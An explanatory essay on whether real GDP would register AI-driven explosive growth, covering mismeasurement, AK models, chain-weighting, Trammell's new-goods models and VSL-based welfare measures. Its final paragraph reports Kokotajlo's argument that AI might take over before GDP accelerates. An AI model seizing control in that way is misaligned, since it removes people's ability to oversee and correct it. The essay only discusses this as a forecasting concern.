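Korinek and McKelvey accept the finding of Syverson and of Byrne and colleagues that mismeasurement was too small to explain the productivity slowdown, and they do not claim that missing AI output materially affects headline growth today. They are concerned that future errors could be larger. Better chips and free websites helped people work or entertain themselves, so human time and attention limited the gains and kept the earlier errors small. If AI can do the work itself, that limit may disappear.

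This argument gives good reason to think true output could grow much faster than before, but weaker reason to think the statistics would miss that growth. Korinek and McKelvey themselves expect that once AI competes with human workers, buyers will compare its price with wages instead of with the price of last year's models. The price might then stop falling, or even rise, and AI's growth would show up in GDP more directly, "if measured correctly". AI would also take a larger share of spending, which would be visible in spending data without a deflator.

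Still, replacing workers could create one large kind of error. Suppose a household used to pay an accountant $300 for a tax return and now gets an equally good one from an AI service for $20. It spends the other $280 on restaurant meals. It has the same tax return and $280 more in meals, so real output has gone up. But if statisticians treat the accountant and the AI as unrelated products, they will record $300 less accounting, $20 more AI and $280 more meals, and no growth. The size of this error depends on what people used to pay the accountant, so it can be large even when AI's share of spending is tiny.

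The same problem arose when phones replaced cameras, and it could arise with any service a worker now provides to a household. If accounting firms adopt the AI and cut their fees, ordinary price indexes should capture the change. But if AI took over services worth 10% of all spending in a single year, on the same terms as the tax return, measured growth would be about 9 points too low that year. The error would then stop unless AI took over other services. To make 30% growth look like 3% year after year, AI would have to take over services worth more than a quarter of all spending every year, and statisticians would have to fail each time to link the old service to the new one.

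## Evidence from theory: why accurately measured GDP might not explode

Most growth models predict that full automation would make output explode. Trammell replies that "output" in these models is not the same thing as real GDP. On this radical version of the mismeasurement objection, real GDP might not explode even if statisticians measured it accurately, with every deflator right and a price for every free service.

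### Machines that build machines

The standard argument imagines an economy in which machines can make everything, including more machines. If each of K machines produces output worth A machines a year, total output is

Y = AK

Each year, people save a fraction s of output, which becomes new machines, and a fraction d of the old machines wears out. The number of machines and output therefore both grow at the rate sA − d, where Trammell and Korinek describe A as the number of machines one machine can build in a year.

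If A is 2, 1,000 machines produce 2,000 machines' worth of output a year. If people save a quarter of that, they add 500 machines, and if a tenth of the old ones wear out, they lose 100. The year ends with 1,400 machines, so the economy grows 40% a year without any new technology. Growth of 30% requires an A of only 1.6, at which a machine working on nothing else could copy itself in seven and a half months. If engineers keep raising A, the growth rate keeps rising.

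Scarce land and minerals would slow growth, but perhaps not by much. In Trammell and Korinek's version with a fixed supply of land, long-run growth equals the rate of technological progress divided by 1 − α, where α is the share of income that goes to inputs people can accumulate. They put the share of land and other natural resources at 5% or less. At 5%, full automation would raise α from about 33% to 95%, and long-run growth from 1.5 to 20 times the rate of technological progress.

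Davidson adds that even after technology reached its physical limits, output would keep growing at s times the highest possible A, minus depreciation. Trammell suggests how high A might go by pointing out that octopuses can multiply about 250,000-fold in a year. He thinks robots could eventually multiply faster.

His second argument for explosive growth doesn't depend on the AK formula. If robots could do everything people do but 100 times faster, they could fit the next thousand years of inventions and new products into ten.

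### Cheap goods and chain-weighting

In the AK model, output (Y) is the quantity of a single good. Real GDP has to combine many goods whose prices change, and some writers think this alone would hide an explosion. In *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, Wentworth (2021) argued that real GDP mostly tracks the goods that technology has changed least. In his example, the price of brass falls by 90% and people buy five times as much, while the price and quantity of apples stay the same. Real GDP triples at the old prices but rises by only 36% at the new ones. He wrote that statisticians use recent prices, so goods count for little once they have become cheap. He concluded that real GDP would look smooth even after a massive jump in AI, since some things would still be expensive.

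Most rich countries have abandoned this method. Wentworth noted that BEA switched to chain-weighting in 1996, though he thought his conclusion would still hold, and a commenter pointed out that nearly all OECD countries now do the same. Chain-weighting gives brass a large weight while it is still expensive, and in his example the Fisher index shows real GDP doubling. If AI suddenly made a large part of what people buy much cheaper and more plentiful, chained GDP would jump.

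Fixed prices can also exaggerate growth if the prices are old. The San Francisco Fed's *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data* compares fixed weights with chain-weighting for the American boom of the late 1990s. In 1998 the economy grew by 6.6% with fixed weights and by just under 4% with chain-weighting.

Another commenter showed that if people always divide their spending among goods in the same proportions, chained GDP tracks welfare exactly, however far any one price falls. More generally, this works when everyone has the same homothetic tastes. One can then write utility U so that doubling the quantity of every good doubles U. Since relative prices reflect what people would give up for a little more of each good, a good's share of spending equals its contribution to U, and

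Σᵢ σᵢ gᵢ = growth rate of U

Trammell's argument is about what happens when tastes are not like this.

### Food and string quartets

Trammell starts with an economy that makes only food, and 5% more of it each year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows by 1% a year. People enjoy both, but there is a limit to how much either can improve a person's day. Total utility is the sum of the utility from each good:

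u(c) = ū + (c + c̄)^(1−θ) / (1−θ), with θ > 1

Here c is the quantity consumed, ū is the most utility the good can provide, and c̄ is a constant that makes utility zero when consumption is zero. The higher θ is, the faster the benefit of consuming more declines.

As food becomes plentiful, another meal is worth less and less, and people spend a growing share of their money on concerts. Real GDP growth is the average of 5% and 1%, weighted by those shares. With θ = 2 and large quantities of both goods, spending on food relative to concerts halves about every 18 years. Starting from the year when people spend equally on both:

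| Years later | Food's share of spending | Real GDP growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3.0% |
| 18 | 33% | 2.3% |
| 36 | 20% | 1.8% |
| 54 | 11% | 1.4% |

Growth eventually falls to 1%, even though people eat exactly as well as they would have without string quartets and have the music too. If nobody had invented the quartet, GDP would have kept growing at 5%, and its ratio to GDP in the world with quartets would have risen without limit.

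If all the musicians then retired, people would have the same food as in the world that never had quartets. But their recorded GDP would be lower, because food had less weight in GDP while the musicians were playing. Two economies that produce identical things can thus have different real GDP if their histories differ.

In a 2025 post, Trammell tells a version of this story about AI. At first there is one good, and its output grows by 2% a year. An advance in AI then automates production and makes a second good possible. For 14 years productivity in both grows by 30% a year, and people put all the extra capacity into the second good, since they have enough of the first. By the end, total output is 67 times its starting level, and the first good accounts for only 1/67 of spending. Then productivity stops improving for the second good and starts growing by 100% a year for the first. Real GDP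 now grows by 100%/67, or 1.5% a year, slower than the 2% before AI.

This shows that a fully automated economy can have low GDP growth, but not that the transformation would not show up in GDP. In the example, GDP grows by 30% a year for 14 years before it slows.

Trammell argues that real GDP can be unreliable even though richer countries are plainly better off than poorer ones, because comparing countries, or different years in one country, tells us little about which of two possible futures would be better. He imagines a long list of goods to invent, where output of the first grows by 5% a year, the second by 5/2%, the third by 5/3%, and so on. If people invent n goods, long-run GDP growth is 5/n%, so every extra invention makes people better off but slows growth. Still, at any given time the countries with higher GDP can afford more of everything, and over the centuries GDP and prosperity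 both rise.

Trammell gives two reasons why new goods might grow slowly. Researchers have to divide their efforts among more products, and manufacturers often improve with practice but get little of it while a product is expensive and sells in small numbers. Some new goods, such as semiconductors, have still grown quickly.

### When every good becomes free

In the quartet example, something always remains scarce. Trammell's other model removes this feature. He compares it to books. Anyone can have unlimited digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales*, but readers spend their money on new books, which are still scarce.

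The model has an endless list of goods, numbered by n. Each provides utility of 1 − e^(−x), where x is the quantity consumed, so no good can provide more than one unit. Productivity in making good n at time t is

A = 1/(n − t) until time n, and infinite afterwards

Every good on the list becomes easier and easier to make until it is free and unlimited. Good 5, for example, reaches that point at time 5.

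Let i = n − t be the time left until a good becomes free. Trammell sets total spending at ¼, which makes the algebra simple. People then buy only goods with i below 1, in the quantity −ln(i). Such a good has a weight in spending of −4i ln(i), and its quantity grows at the rate −1/(i ln(i)). The product of the two is always 4:

| Time until free (i) | Quantity bought | Weight in spending | Growth of quantity | Weight × growth |
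|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 1,055% | 400% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 289% | 400% |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.92 | 434% | 400% |

The weights average 1 over the goods people pay for, so real GDP grows at a constant 400% per unit of time. The 400% figure means little because the unit is arbitrary. If the unit is a century, growth is 4% a year. Growth never speeds up, even though output of every good goes to infinity, because people spend nothing on a good by the time its output explodes.

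Trammell tentatively suggests that something like this explains why growth in the richest countries has been so steady for more than a century. He cites work by James Bessen showing that as major categories of goods became more abundant, their share of spending first rose and then fell. Horii's *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (2025) reaches a related result, explaining steady growth in real GDP with a constant number of new goods per year, without requiring quantity, quality or variety to grow exponentially.

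However, the model assumes that goods become free one after another at a steady pace, with utility rising by one unit per unit of time, and AI might change that pace. If AI made all these goods arrive ten times as fast, real GDP would grow ten times as fast too. The model therefore shows that explosions in single goods needn't add up to an explosion in GDP, but it doesn't count against Trammell's own argument about running the same history faster.

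### Farming and full automation

Davidson gives much the same explanation for why gains in farming now add little to GDP growth. As food became plentiful, people valued extra food less, its price fell, and agriculture shrank from a very large share of the economy to a small one. Davidson compares this to making cheese sandwiches. If machines make the bread and the cheese but a person must assemble them, the person's speed limits how many sandwiches get made.

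He concludes that automation has not sped up growth so far because the tasks humans still perform limit growth. Full automation would leave no such tasks. He thinks new tasks wouldn't change this, because humans probably have a finite set of abilities, and machines with all of them could learn any new task as quickly as humans.

Trammell agrees about farming but draws a different conclusion. The slow part of the economy can be a new product that machines make, rather than something only humans can do, so long as machines increase its output more slowly than that of older products. Davidson's point about abilities doesn't rule this out, since a machine might learn to make a new good immediately and still take years to make it abundant. Davidson also concedes that the automation model he discusses, by Philippe Aghion and two co-authors, handles new tasks badly, because adding a task to it can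 only reduce output.

A commenter on Trammell's 2025 post thought it just described Baumol's cost disease, the tendency of spending to shift toward industries where productivity improves slowly. The commenter asked what product people could never have made without full automation, even given unlimited time. If there is none, AI only makes the same shift happen sooner, and past growth remains a reasonable guide to future growth. Trammell accepted the comparison with Baumol, but he expected technology that could automate everything to change which goods people invent, not only how soon they get them.

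Davidson also points out that tasks only humans can do don't limit growth until they take up a large share of spending, so growth can be explosive before then. The same is true of new goods, which counts against Trammell's argument. Suppose that AI doubles output of every existing good each year, while new goods start at 1% of spending and their output grows by 1% a year. With the utility function from the quartet example and θ = 2, new goods take about seven years to reach half of spending, and real GDP rises roughly a hundredfold before growth settles near 1%. With θ = 5, so that people tire of the old goods much faster, GDP still triples within a few years. GDP would show no boom only if spending moved to new goods almost as soon as output of the old ones started growing rapidly.

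### How likely Trammell thinks it is

Trammell doesn't claim this outcome is the most likely. He calls both arguments for explosive growth powerful, and in 2025 he wrote that he would be surprised if the effect of new goods alone outweighed the boost from automation. His central guess is that if machines automate everything, growth will peak at a million to ten million times today's rate.

He nevertheless gives even odds that growth never exceeds ten times today's rate, which is about 30% a year. He gets there in two steps:

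- There is a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply permanently limits GDP before growth rises more than tenfold. His candidates include natural beaches, historical artifacts, cleared flight paths for private jets, governance and "the human touch".
- In the other two-thirds of cases, he gives a one-in-four chance that growth still peaks at no more than ten times today's rate. That adds one-sixth, for a total of one-half.

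New goods account for only part of that last sixth, which also includes slow adoption and regulation. Most of the probability of slow growth comes from ordinary scarcity. Trammell thinks GDP behaves oddly even in those cases. Banning human labor, or the renting of beaches and historical artifacts, would remove several of these limits and make GDP explode again, but it would leave people worse off.

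### What to measure instead

Wentworth suggested valuing output at old prices, arguing that GDP at 1960 prices indicates how strange today's world would look to someone from 1960. Trammell rejects this because turning the oceans into orange juice would make output at last year's prices astronomical, yet would create "a weird world of free orange juice" rather than a transformed economy.

He doubts that any one index can replace GDP. To measure how fast civilization is using up the universe's resources, he would track energy consumption. For rules that should take effect only after AI has changed the economy, in a 2025 post he suggests using capital's share of income. A basic income, for example, might start to scale up once that share passed 80%. Like Nordhaus's test of the same share, this avoids the problem of price indexes. He grants that GDP growth may be a fair guide to how fast the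 world feels like it is changing, provided people's attention roughly follows their spending.

For living standards he proposes the measure behind the Stanford estimate that City Journal described. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, start from the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is how much money people will give up to avoid a small risk of death, scaled up to a whole life. Someone who dies loses all their remaining lifetime utility, W. The VSL is therefore W divided by the utility of one more dollar. Interest rates help to show how that last quantity changes. If people can earn interest at rate i and discount the future at rate ρ, the utility of an extra dollar must change at the rate ρ − i. Hence:

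growth of W = growth of VSL + ρ − i

The formula doesn't require a price index, and it covers new goods, free goods and cleaner air. In the United States from 1940 to 2024, the VSL grew by 6.0% a year and the interest rate averaged 4.7%. Assuming ρ is 1%, lifetime utility grew by 2.3% a year, or nearly sevenfold in total. Another way of estimating the VSL gives about a fivefold increase.

The results for shorter periods are harder to believe. Estimated lifetime utility grew by 10.1% a year in the 1940s and fell by 0.5% a year from 1980 to 2024. An error of one percentage point in the interest rate changes the estimated growth rate by one point a year. Trammell and Jones find that lifetime utility has more than halved since 1940 if the right rate is four points above the Treasury bill rate. Many estimates of the VSL also come from the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs, and a fully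 automated economy would provide little such data.

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, made an older case against GDP that doesn't depend on how the index is constructed. He argued that AI might take over before GDP accelerates at all, in which case faster growth would come too late to warn forecasters. He was objecting partly to Cotra's definition of transformative AI, which, as he quotes it, requires software that could speed up growth tenfold if people used it everywhere it was profitable. AI could meet that definition before it had any effect on GDP. When a commenter on the post defended the use of national data, Kokotajlo agreed that the GDP of the most advanced countries was a better guide than gross world product, since growth would probably accelerate there first, but he thought that most of his objections still applied.
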